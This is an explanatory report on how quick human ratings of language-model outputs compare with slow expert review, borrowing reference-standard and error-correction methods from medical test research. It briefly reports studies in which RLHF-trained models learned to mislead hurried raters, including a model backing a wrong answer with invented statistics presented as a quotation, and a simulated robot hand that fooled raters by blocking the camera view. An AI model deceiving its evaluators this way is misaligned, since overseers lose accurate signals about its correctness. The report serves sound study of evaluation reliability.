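# Extended, unconstrained review as a reference standard for time-limited ratings of AI outputs

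## Quick ratings, slow review and the idea of a reference standard

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on people to judge what the models write. A rater reads a question and one or more answers, then records whether an answer is correct or which answer is better. Developers use these verdicts to train their models and to compare one model with another. Most raters decide within seconds or minutes, and many cannot consult the text that an answer is about or run the code it contains. To find out what these raters miss, researchers compare their verdicts with those of evaluators who had more time, the full text or the tools to run the code. These comparisons use the second verdict as the standard for judging the first. Whether it is good enough to be the standard is a separate question, and medical researchers, who routinely score quick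 tests against slow ones, have useful terms for discussing it.

### How ratings train and rank models

The most common form of rating is a comparison. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual screen, which shows two answers to the same prompt and a scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Some early projects used eight points instead of five, which rules out a tie. Before training, developers generally discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the rater preferred. Other screens ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a single answer, or a thumbs up or down. Paid raters can have more to do. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, contractors who rate ChatGPT read a prompt, summarise in a sentence what the user wanted, compare four answers, note at least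 three points on which the answers meet or miss the intended behaviour, and score each answer from 1 to 7.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such verdicts to train a language model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps. First, people rate a sample of the model's outputs. Developers then train a separate reward model to imitate those ratings, so that it can score outputs no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model over many rounds of trial and scoring so that its outputs score higher with the reward model, which stands in for the human raters at this step.

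The reward model commonly rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer gets a number r, and the formula sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal numbers each have a one-half chance of being chosen, and an answer with a lead of two points has a chance of about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the numbers until the chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The number r measures how likely an answer is to win a rater's vote, and the formula doesn't include whether the answer is true.

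RLHF is now one stage of a longer process called post-training. Lambert discusses it alongside a newer method that rewards a model only when an automatic check, such as comparison with the known answer to a sum, confirms the result. Developers also use language models for some of the rating. Human ratings therefore matter most where no automatic check exists, and Lambert notes that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

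People also use ratings to rank finished models. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads two models' answers and votes for one or declares a tie. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that companies use these votes to evaluate, train and advertise their products, although the voters are often untrained and anonymous and may spend only a minute on each vote.

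### Why most ratings are quick

A time-limited rating is a verdict that a rater gives within a fixed or customary time, usually between a few seconds and a few minutes. Visitors to Arena set their own limit, while paid raters work to one set by someone else, mainly because of cost.

Rating 100,000 comparisons takes 5,000 hours at three minutes each and 100,000 hours at an hour each. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. At that wage, with one rater per comparison, the slower review raises the wage bill from $75,000 to $1.5 million. At the $50 an hour that some ChatGPT raters earn, the slower review costs $5 million. Specialists cost even more. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which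 relays a Bloomberg report. Even with quick ratings, some projects already have more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document reported by 404 Media and described in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

Project schedules also limit the time available for review. In Lambert's example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers ratings in weekly batches over six weeks, and the developer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If a review arrives a month late, the developer may have already replaced the model.

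Casper and colleagues observe that many raters receive a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* recalls a client who cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that exceeded the limit. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a newspaper account of a Google rater whose time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg, reports that raters of Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, sometimes had as little as three minutes.

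Individual complaints of this kind are little evidence of how typical the conditions are. The survey is broader, and more than half of its respondents who receive an estimated time per task felt that the estimate is often too short for accurate work. But the Alphabet Workers Union helped run the survey and recruited through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be over-represented. Raters' feeling of being rushed also doesn't measure how many errors the rush causes, which would require comparing their ratings with slower verdicts.

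Researchers have mostly responded to the expense by trying to buy fewer ratings, not necessarily slower ones. For instance, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses an algorithm to choose the pairs of answers most worth asking about.

### Correct, approved, predicted to be approved

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that are easy to run together. What developers want, which they write R\*, is that the answer be right or the program work. What developers can collect is R^human, the approval of an individual person, typically under time pressure. What training actually maximises is R^train, usually the reward model's score, a cheap automatic substitute for that approval. For any output, the distance between the last and the first splits into two parts:

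R^train − R\* = (R^train − R^human) + (R^human − R\*)

The first bracket is the reward model's error in predicting the raters, which more ratings or a better reward model will reduce. The second is the raters' own error in telling right answers from wrong ones. More ratings of the same kind will not reduce this second error, because even a reward model that predicted hurried raters perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

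Random rating errors do less harm than errors that many raters make in the same direction. If a rater misclicks, or chooses at random, as one contractor admitted doing according to International Business Times Australia, the errors affect good and bad answers alike, so they add noise but not bias. Shared errors do bias the ratings, and Casper and colleagues warn that errors can be correlated across raters. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research on the answers that get past people who rely on shortcuts, which are those that sound assertive, agree with the reader or are long. A model trained for approval can then improve its score by being right more often or by sounding right more often, and Wen and colleagues set out to test on human raters whether it does the latter.

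One question in their study concerned redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The options were that the change (A) could improve publications overall or (B) would bring publishers more funds. The model chose B, the wrong answer, and supported it with what looked like a quotation from the reading passage. According to the quotation, named researchers had calculated that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American economy. The rater, who had three minutes, agreed with the model and explained that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

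A reviewer who spent an hour with the passage would find two flaws in this answer. Wen and colleagues classify its statistical evidence as invented by the model, which a careful search of the passage can reveal. The figures also describe gains to whole economies, which have no direct bearing on what publishers receive. A reader can notice this second flaw from the answer alone by thinking about the figures.

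### The reference standard

Nobody can say that the rater was wrong without knowing that A was right. The question came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Three to five people, working without a time limit, determined each correct answer. Researchers call this kind of recorded answer a gold label, though medical researchers use the word "gold" more carefully.

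*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reports on the accuracy of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. A gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. The test under evaluation is called the index test. For AI outputs, the index test is the time-limited rating, and the condition is that the output is correct. The reference standard is extended review, in which an evaluator gives a verdict without a binding time limit, usually with the full source material or tools.

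Treating the best available test as free of error can substantially change the estimated accuracy of another test, as a study of COVID-19 testing shows. In *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, Hartnack, Nilius and colleagues (2023) re-analysed the results of 1,462 people at a Swiss testing centre who had each taken a rapid antigen test and a PCR test, the slower laboratory method. PCR was positive for 141 people, and the antigen test was positive for 92 of them, so it detected about 65% of infections if PCR is assumed to be always right. Hartnack and colleagues then dropped that assumption and used a statistical model that estimates the error rates of both tests together, from the pattern of agreement in three groups of patients. In this analysis, PCR was very good but imperfect, with false positives in about 2.3% of uninfected people, and the antigen test's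 estimated detection rate rose to 82.7%.

The small flaw caused such a large jump because most of the people at the centre were healthy. By the model's estimates, about 1,350 of them had no infection, and a 2.3% false-alarm rate among them gives roughly 31 false alarms. More than half of the 49 infections that the quick test had "missed" were therefore probably not infections. The new figure is imprecise (its 95% interval runs from 66.8% to 100%), and Hartnack and colleagues concede that the true value cannot be determined empirically.

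The same arithmetic applies to ratings of AI outputs. When most answers are good, a slow reviewer who wrongly marks two or three in every hundred as faulty will create a large share of the faults that quick raters appear to miss. *STARD 2015* cautions that accuracy estimates can shift with the definition of the reference standard. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* goes further and says that when nobody can establish the condition with certainty, a study can measure only how well the test and the reference agree. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) explains that most conditions have no single error-free test. Medical researchers often respond by broadening the reference, and some studies have a panel of experts decide the diagnosis.

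The analogy to medical testing doesn't fit every kind of rating. A patient either has the virus or doesn't, whatever the test result, and a program either crashes or doesn't, however it is rated. But when people disagree about which of two condolence letters is better, there may be no fact for a slower judge to find.

### What "slow" changes

"Slow" is shorthand, because a slow review usually changes three conditions at once: time, source access (whether the evaluator can read the full text the output is about), and execution access (whether the evaluator can run the program under review).

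With more time, an evaluator can reread, follow an argument to its end and check the last item of a list as carefully as the first, but cannot recover missing information. A rater who sees only a summary cannot learn from it what was left out, however long they study it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by rating flat pictures of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which in the pictures looked the same as moving towards it. The raters needed a second camera angle to see the difference, and more time with the same pictures would not have helped.

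Having access to a text without time to read it can be nearly as useless as having no access. The passages in QuALITY average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or just under 4,000 words, which take about a quarter of an hour to read. Raters with three minutes, like those in Wen and colleagues' study, have the whole passage but cannot read most of it. Casper and colleagues call this "effective partial observability".

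An evaluator who runs a program doesn't have to trace its logic line by line, but someone must still think of inputs on which it might fail. Benchmarks often include such inputs, chosen in advance. APPS, a collection of programming problems, has an average of 34 tests per problem. People wrote these tests without a time limit, and a computer can run them in seconds.

The expertise and number of evaluators tend to change along with these conditions. A developer who pays for an hour of someone's attention will want that person to be qualified, so expertise rises with time. A lawyer may spot a false citation in one minute that a layperson would miss in sixty. Longer reviews often use more evaluators as well, because a majority vote removes individual mistakes, though not a misconception that the whole panel shares. Wen and colleagues say researchers typically establish correctness with several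 untimed experts, which combines three of the five differences.

Comparing one hurried layperson who lacks the document with three unhurried specialists who have it can reveal a gap, but a developer can't tell from that comparison which of the specialists' advantages to pay for. Giving raters the document may cost almost nothing, while giving them an hour multiplies the wage bill by twenty, on the figures above.

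### The truth or a second opinion

When a quick rater approves an answer and a slow reviewer rejects it, both may have been looking for the same fact, and the reviewer was better placed and found it. In that case the rater made an error, and anything that brings ratings closer to the reviewer's is an improvement. But the reviewer may instead be judging differently, because they are stricter, feel obliged to find some fault after an hour of paid searching, or have a specialist's idea of quality that the answer's intended readers don't share. Counting the disagreement as the rater's error would then assume that the reviewer is right, which is the point in dispute.

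Some properties of AI outputs can be checked conclusively, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage or whether a program crashes. Much of what people ask of language models, such as advice, summaries and explanations, can't be checked as conclusively. So whenever we compare quick and slow ratings, we should ask whether the slow verdict is the truth about the output or only a second opinion.

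## How a comparison of fast and slow verdicts is set up and scored

Researchers compare fast and slow verdicts in much the same way whether they regard the slow verdict as the truth or as a second opinion. They draw a sample of outputs, collect a time-limited rating and a slow verdict on each one, and count how often the two differ. Most of the difficulty is in collecting the verdicts so that a difference between them has only one plausible cause.

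### Collecting the verdicts

The sample should be a random draw from the outputs the researcher wants to know about, or one that can be weighted to represent them. Wen and colleagues, who compared a model before and after RLHF, used 250 questions for each task. They chose 200 on which both versions of the model were right or both were wrong, balancing right and wrong answers. This gave them plenty of wrong answers to test raters on and let them compare the two versions on similar outputs. They drew the other 50 from questions on which only one version was right, then weighted the ratings to estimate the rates for the whole set of questions.

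The researchers assigned questions to raters at random and didn't reveal which version had written each answer. Raters chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure rating counted as rejection. Counting "unsure" as approval could only have raised the approval rate and the false positive rate, with no change in the raters' opinions. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* notes that STARD 2015, the checklist for medical tests, calls for researchers to define such cut-offs.

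The choice of raters also affects the result. Wen and colleagues gave recruits ten practice items and dropped anyone who was careless, cheated or had very low accuracy, which left 35 of 45 for the reading task and 10 of 20 for the programming task. Raters who passed this screening probably make fewer mistakes than anonymous voters on public websites.

The slow reviewer should not see the fast verdict. A reviewer who knows that someone has approved an answer may lean towards approving it too, which would make the fast rating look more accurate than it is. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a checklist for studies of dental tests, warn of this bias wherever the reference standard requires subjective interpretation. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of screening children for rheumatic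 heart disease, a blinded panel of seven experts reviewed the confirmatory heart scans. At least two of them read each scan, and a third reader settled disagreements. Gold labels that people chose before the model answered, such as those in QuALITY, are automatically blind.

### The table and the four rates

Suppose a researcher has fast and slow verdicts on 100 outputs, and 60 of the outputs are correct by the reference standard. Fast raters approve 54 of those 60 and 18 of the 40 wrong ones.

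| | Correct by the reference | Wrong by the reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rater approves | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Fast rater rejects | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Four rates summarise the table, and all of them inherit any mistakes in the reference standard.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | share of all outputs that the rater approves | 72 of 100, or 72% |
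| False positive rate | share of wrong outputs that the rater approves | 18 of 40, or 45% |
| False negative rate | share of correct outputs that the rater rejects | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| Evaluation error rate | share of all outputs on which rater and reference disagree | 24 of 100, or 24% |

Medical researchers usually report the complements of the false rejection and false approval rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the rater approves (90% here), and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that the rater rejects (55%).

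The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, here 18 out of 40, or 45%. It is easily confused with the share of approved outputs that are wrong, which is 18 out of 72, or 25%, and is the error rate for a user who trusts approvals. The other 75% of approved outputs are correct. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines the medical equivalent of this figure as the positive predictive value, the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. This value depends on how common the disease is as well as on the test. If the model were right 90% of the time and the raters were no better at spotting errors, about 95% of approved outputs would be correct.

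When a rating compares two answers, the table uses "A is better" and "B is better" instead of "correct" and "wrong". The labels A and B are arbitrary, so the distinction between false positives and false negatives is usually meaningless, and researchers report only how often the fast and slow choices disagree and how often each model wins.

### Why the approval rate isn't enough

The raters in the example approved 72% of outputs from a model that was right 60% of the time. A reader who has only the approval rate can't distinguish this model from one that is right 72% of the time and is rated without error.

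The approval rate differs from the true rate by the number of false approvals minus the number of false rejections, here 18 minus 6. Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel. If the raters had wrongly rejected 18 correct outputs instead of 6, they would have approved 60 outputs, the same as the number of correct ones, while misjudging 36 of the 100.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the direction of the bias. They write about language models that grade other models' answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a hurried person. If c is the share of outputs that are correct, then

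approval rate = sensitivity × c + false positive rate × (1 − c)

With the example's figures, approval is 0.45 + 0.45c. Approval overstates correctness when c is below about 82% and understates it above that point, where there are few wrong outputs to approve and many correct ones to reject. Approval is also an insensitive measure of progress, because a model that becomes right ten points more often gains only 4.5 points of approval. If the model's accuracy stays the same but it learns to get ten points more of its wrong answers past the raters, approval rises by four points, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement in accuracy.

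The evaluation error rate also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of correct and wrong outputs. If the model improved to 90% accuracy and the raters treated correct and wrong outputs exactly as before, their error rate would fall from 24% to 13.5%. With a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong outputs, it would be 27.5%, so researchers who use balanced samples have to weight the results. The false positive rate would stay at 45% in both cases.

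The false positive rate can still vary with the kind of mistake, since subtle errors are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating the rate only on questions that both versions of their model answered wrongly.

### One difference at a time

Slow reviewers usually have several advantages at once, so a researcher can't tell from an error rate of 24% why the fast raters erred. To measure the effect of time, the researcher gives both groups the same material and tools and changes only the time limit. Studying time and source access together requires four groups: a short limit with and without the source text, and a long limit with and without it. This design can also show whether extra time helps only the raters who have the text.

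The two groups, or arms, should contain the same kind of evaluator, and the simplest way to do this is to randomly assign people from one pool. Nobody should judge the same output twice, because someone who has already rated an answer quickly starts the slow review knowing the question and may want to defend their earlier opinion. Wen and colleagues showed each evaluator a question only once because a second encounter might make the person better at judging it. Each person can still do both fast and slow reviews, provided they are of different outputs.

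In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), a study of AI systems that build software, three experts spent about 58 hours in total checking whether the systems' work met a list of requirements. They then debated their verdicts for another 28.5 hours until they agreed, and the consensus became the final human result. This is a reasonable way to get a careful verdict, but if an expert's first verdict differed from the consensus, the cause could be the extra time, the second look or a colleague's persuasiveness.

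Using a panel as the standard creates a similar problem even when its members never meet. Suppose three raters are as hurried and fallible as those in the worked example and make independent mistakes. If they vote, the majority wrongly rejects about 3% of correct outputs, down from 10%, and wrongly approves about 43% of bad ones, down from 45%. Total errors fall from 24 per 100 outputs to about 19. If a study compared single raters with a voting panel that also had no time limit, the researcher might credit the panel's whole advantage to time.

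Voting also has little effect on false approvals in this case, because it amplifies whichever verdict is more common. If each rater approved 60% of wrong outputs, a majority of three would approve about 65% of them.

A fair comparison scores one fast rater and one slow reviewer against a third verdict, because a slow reviewer scored against their own verdict is right by definition. If an answer key exists, the researcher can score both people against it. Otherwise, two slow reviewers can judge each output separately. If they disagree with each other on 20% of outputs, a fast rater who disagrees with one of them on 24% is doing nearly as well as another slow reviewer would.

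Wen and colleagues calculate error rates for the reading task by comparing the verdicts of individuals under time pressure with QuALITY's gold labels, which a group produced without that pressure. This difference matters less for their main question, whether RLHF made the model's answers harder to judge, because they used the same answer key before and after training. It matters a great deal for a reader who treats the error rate as the effect of the three-minute limit, because the rate also reflects the difference between an individual and a group.

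### Assigned time and observed time

People spend longer on hard items, so the verdict times that rating software can record are a poor guide to whether slower ratings are better.

Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are easy to judge and 50 are hard. Raters spend one minute on each easy output and get 10% of them wrong, and spend three minutes on each hard one and get 40% wrong. If they had spent only one minute on each hard output, they would have got 50% wrong. The extra time prevented five errors, but the recorded three-minute ratings are wrong four times as often as the one-minute ratings.

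Some psychologists and economists have used response times to infer whether a choice was intuitive or deliberate, but this inference is disputed. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* explains that people take longest to choose between two options they value equally and speed up as their preference for either one grows. In its hypothetical example, two experimenters offer people from the same population a series of choices between an ale and a bourbon. If one happens to pick ales that people like better and the other happens to pick better bourbons, their response times could point to opposite conclusions about which drink people favour by instinct. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, adds that differences between people can also confound the comparison, and that the faster of two groups may still be slow enough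 to be deliberating. Similarly, a ten-minute limit is short compared with an hour but long compared with the one minute that a visitor to Arena might spend.

Assigning review times at random makes hard outputs equally likely to get three minutes or an hour. Raters in the same group may still spend different amounts of time, though. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* reports an experiment on social choices made under time pressure, with no time limit, or after a compulsory ten-second delay. Even under time pressure, people took longer over closer choices. Under the delay, many had probably decided before the ten seconds were up, so the recorded times didn't show how long they had thought. Similarly, a rater who must keep a page open for an hour may not spend the hour reviewing.

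A researcher should therefore compare everyone who had the short limit with everyone who had the long one, including people who finished early. Grouping raters by the minutes they used would let the difficulty of the items affect the comparison again. Recorded times are still useful for checking whether a limit constrained the raters. In Wen and colleagues' study, the reading raters used the full three minutes, while the programming raters averaged about nine of their ten. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models, asks developers who give a human baseline to report separately the time allowed, the average time spent and the resources available to participants.

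### Correcting a large fast sample with a small slow one

Slow review of every output is usually too expensive, but a developer with many fast ratings can have slow reviewers check a random sample and use the results to correct the rest. Statisticians call this double sampling.

Suppose that fast raters approve 720 of 1,000 outputs. Slow reviewers check a random 100 and find that 75% of the approved outputs in this subsample are correct, along with 21.4% of the rejected ones. (These are the figures from the table, 54 of 72 and 6 of 28.) The developer applies both shares to the full set:

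720 × 0.75 + 280 × 0.214 = 540 + 60 = 600

So about 600 of the 1,000 outputs are correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing each fast verdict with the share of correct outputs among those given that verdict, then averaging over the large sample.

Two other methods use the same data differently. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which two medical statisticians published in 1978, rearranges the approval formula above to solve for c:

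c = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.72 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.60

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the average error from the fast approval rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for machine-learning predictions of any origin. In the subsample, fast raters approved 72% and slow reviewers 60%, so the fast rate is 12 points too high and the corrected rate is 72% − 12 points = 60%. The correction remains valid even when the predictions are poor, although poor predictions don't make the estimate more precise (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026).

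All three methods give 60% here because the random 100 happened to have the same approval rate as the full 1,000, but the methods differ considerably in precision. The margins below come from putting the example's figures into the variance formulas that Chen and colleagues give.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Slow verdicts on the 100 alone | 60% | ±9.6 |
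| Translating fast verdicts | 60% | ±8.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±9.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 60% | ±18.2 |

The raw approval rate has a margin of error of only ±2.8 points, but that margin is centered on the wrong value. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan a study as if predictions were gold labels will overestimate its power to detect a difference and collect too few observations.

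Plain prediction-powered inference does slightly worse here than ignoring the fast verdicts. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight that reduces the influence of the fast verdicts when they are unreliable. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, the best weight makes the method as precise as translation.

Even the best method gains little in this example. The 900 extra fast verdicts narrow the margin by about as much as 28 extra slow ones would. At three minutes for a fast verdict and an hour for a slow one, the fast verdicts take 45 hours and the slow ones 28. A developer who already has the fast verdicts loses nothing by using them, but one who only wants to know how often the model is right would do better to spend the time on slow reviews. If the raters were more accurate, approving 10% of wrong outputs and rejecting 5% of correct ones, the same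 900 fast verdicts would be worth about 190 slow ones.

Lee and colleagues derive a similar threshold for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Even with unlimited fast verdicts, and with half of the outputs correct, the correction beats the same number of slow verdicts used alone only if the fast judge is right at least 85% of the time on both correct and wrong outputs. None of the seven language models they tested as judges on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough.

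The subsample must be random because the shares found in it apply to the unchecked outputs only if the checked ones are typical of them. Developers may want to check only the outputs that raters approved, since those are the ones they intend to use. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. In prostate screening, for example, doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so there is little information on how many of the other men have cancer, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the bias usually leads researchers to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. In an extreme case, if reviewers checked only the 72 approved outputs in the worked example, the raters would appear to have approved every correct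 output and rejected no wrong ones.

Approved and rejected outputs don't need to be checked at the same rate. In the study of children's heart disease, every child who screened positive had the confirmatory scan, as did a random sample of those who screened negative. The researchers estimated the missing results statistically. Developers could likewise check every rejected output and one in ten approved outputs, as long as they pick the approved ones at random and adjust for the different rates in the calculation.

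A small subsample can make a correction very fragile. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had found one false positive among 32 uninfected women, and correcting for that error rate lowers the estimate to 2.4%. If that one woman had tested negative, the estimate would have been about 5.6%. The reported standard error, 3.7 points, is larger than the 2.4% estimate.

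### Reusing a correction on another model

A developer that has paid for slow reviews of one model's outputs may want to reuse the correction on the next model. Suppose fast raters approve 640 of a new model's 1,000 outputs, and the developer corrects that count with figures from the old subsample. Translating the verdicts gives an estimate of 557 correct outputs, prediction-powered inference gives 520, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 422.

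The three estimates differ because each depends on a different quantity staying the same. Translation is valid if approved outputs are still correct 75% of the time. This will generally be false if the new model is worse, because more of the outputs that raters approve will be wrong. The Rogan-Gladen correction is valid if the raters still approve 90% of correct outputs and 45% of wrong ones. Lee and colleagues consider this more plausible when the judge and the instructions haven't changed. In their simulations, only this correction remained unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the checked sample and the rest.

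But the raters' error rates may depend on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested language-model judges on biology questions answered by two models. Each judge was measured by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. One judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, and the other scored 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, one comparison came out confidently in favour of the less accurate model.

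The worked example can produce the same reversal. Suppose that a second model is right 55% of the time, five points less often than the first, but writes more convincing wrong answers, so that raters approve 65% of them instead of 45%. Its approval rate is about 79%, against 72% for the first model. Correcting that 79% with the old error rates gives an estimate that the second model is right 75% of the time. The correction has widened its false lead from 7 points to 15, and the developer would discover this only by running slow reviews of the second model's outputs too.

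## What more time changes

Slow reviews cost more than quick ratings mainly because they take longer, so developers need to know how much the extra time improves verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks. Researchers have varied the time people had to answer questions about stories, sort newspaper articles and examine pathology slides, and they have given skilled non-specialists more than half an hour for a single science question. The results range from a gain of more than 40 percentage points to almost no gain.

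### Forty-five seconds against a full reading

The largest gain comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the collection of multiple-choice questions that Wen and colleagues later used. Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, to write questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions about it with four possible answers per question.

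Pang and colleagues then had other people answer the questions under two conditions. They drew both groups from the same 45 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, all of whom had passed a reading test. In the quick condition, five workers answered each question. They could study the question and its options for as long as they liked before revealing the text. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for words, and after it disappeared they had five seconds to choose an answer. In the untimed condition, three to five workers read the whole text and then answered all twenty questions about it.

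The gold label was the option that received more than half of the votes from the untimed readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues kept the 6,737 of 7,620 questions that had such a majority and that most untimed readers considered clear and answerable.

On 49.9% of these questions, the majority of the hurried workers chose a wrong answer. Individually, hurried workers were right 48.2% of the time, while untimed readers matched the gold label 91.2% of the time. Random guessing would score 25%. Pang and colleagues also trained a language model on tens of thousands of other reading questions and tested it on these with only the questions and options. It scored 43.3%, about five points below the hurried workers, who had 40 seconds with the text.

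These figures overstate how much extra time helps on ordinary questions, because the writers were paid more for questions that readers couldn't answer by skimming. They earned $12.50 for each text, plus $1.20 for every question that most untimed readers answered as intended and found clear but most hurried readers got wrong. On average, 4.2 of a writer's ten questions earned the bonus, which made up almost 30% of the pay. Pang and colleagues wanted such questions because they were building a test of long-document comprehension. They also gave the writers feedback after each round and dropped two whose work fell short. People who ask about a document for their own purposes presumably ask more questions that can be answered by searching the text.

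Hurried workers did much better on easier questions. Pang and colleagues included some of these in the quick tasks to catch workers who were guessing. One, for example, asked who had spoken a particular line, which a word search could answer. Workers got 83.8% of the easier questions right, so their error rate at 45 seconds was about 16%, compared with 52% on the harder questions.

The untimed figure is also somewhat inflated, because each untimed reader's own vote counted towards the gold label, and Pang and colleagues replaced the answers of workers who fell below 75%. But a new panel whose votes didn't count towards the gold labels agreed with 93.5% of them, so these choices can explain only a small part of the difference.

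The hurried workers also improved with practice. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. The time limit stayed the same, and the writers were getting feedback meant to make their questions harder. If an experiment compares new raters on a short limit with experienced reviewers on a long one, a gain of almost 20 points from experience could therefore look like an effect of extra time.

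### One reading for twenty answers

An adult reading silently at an ordinary pace of 250 words a minute needs about a quarter of an hour for a QuALITY text. In 40 seconds, that reader covers about 170 words, or 4% of the text. In three minutes, the limit in Wen and colleagues' study, the same reader covers 750 words, or 19%. Someone who reads twice as fast would still see well under half of the text in three minutes.

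A worker who searches for keywords doesn't need to read from the beginning. When Pang and colleagues asked untimed readers how much of the text each question required, about three-quarters of the responses were less than a third. This share was only slightly lower for the questions that hurried workers failed (74%) than for the rest (78%), although readers often disagreed in these estimates. Hurried workers therefore had to find the right part of the text, and the wording of the options gave them little help. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the text gives the right answer only 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

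The untimed readers didn't spend long on each question either. Pang and colleagues estimate from worker surveys that reading a text and answering its twenty questions, plus three follow-up questions about each, took 50 to 60 minutes, or two and a half to three minutes per question. The hurried workers took 11 to 12 minutes for ten questions, or just over a minute each, which includes reading the question before the clock started. The answers that became the gold labels therefore took only two to three times as long as the hurried ones, which were wrong half the time.

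Subtracting 15 minutes of reading from the untimed task leaves 35 to 45 minutes for 80 questions, including follow-ups, or about half a minute each. Untimed readers may therefore have spent no more time on each question than hurried workers did, and their advantage was that they had already read the text.

Slow review can therefore cost much less than the twentyfold wage bill calculated earlier, which assumed a separate hour for every comparison. A developer who pays for 20 three-minute ratings of answers about one document is already buying an hour of work, but no rater reads more than about a fifth of the document. That hour could instead go to one person, who would read the whole document and judge all 20 answers.

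This only works when there are many outputs about the same document, such as summaries from several models or a long list of questions about one contract. It also makes errors less independent, since a reader who misunderstands the document may misjudge every answer about it. To guard against this, Pang and colleagues gave a text to someone else when a worker disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of the questions about it, because the worker might have misunderstood something crucial.

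### Short limits on a simpler judgement

Researchers who evaluate search engines have tested time limits more directly. They often need people to make thousands of judgements about whether a document is relevant to a given request. For *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to make these judgements under various time limits. They found that limits improved the quality of the judgements, which was best at 25 to 30 seconds per document. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in detail and suggests a different explanation for the improvement.

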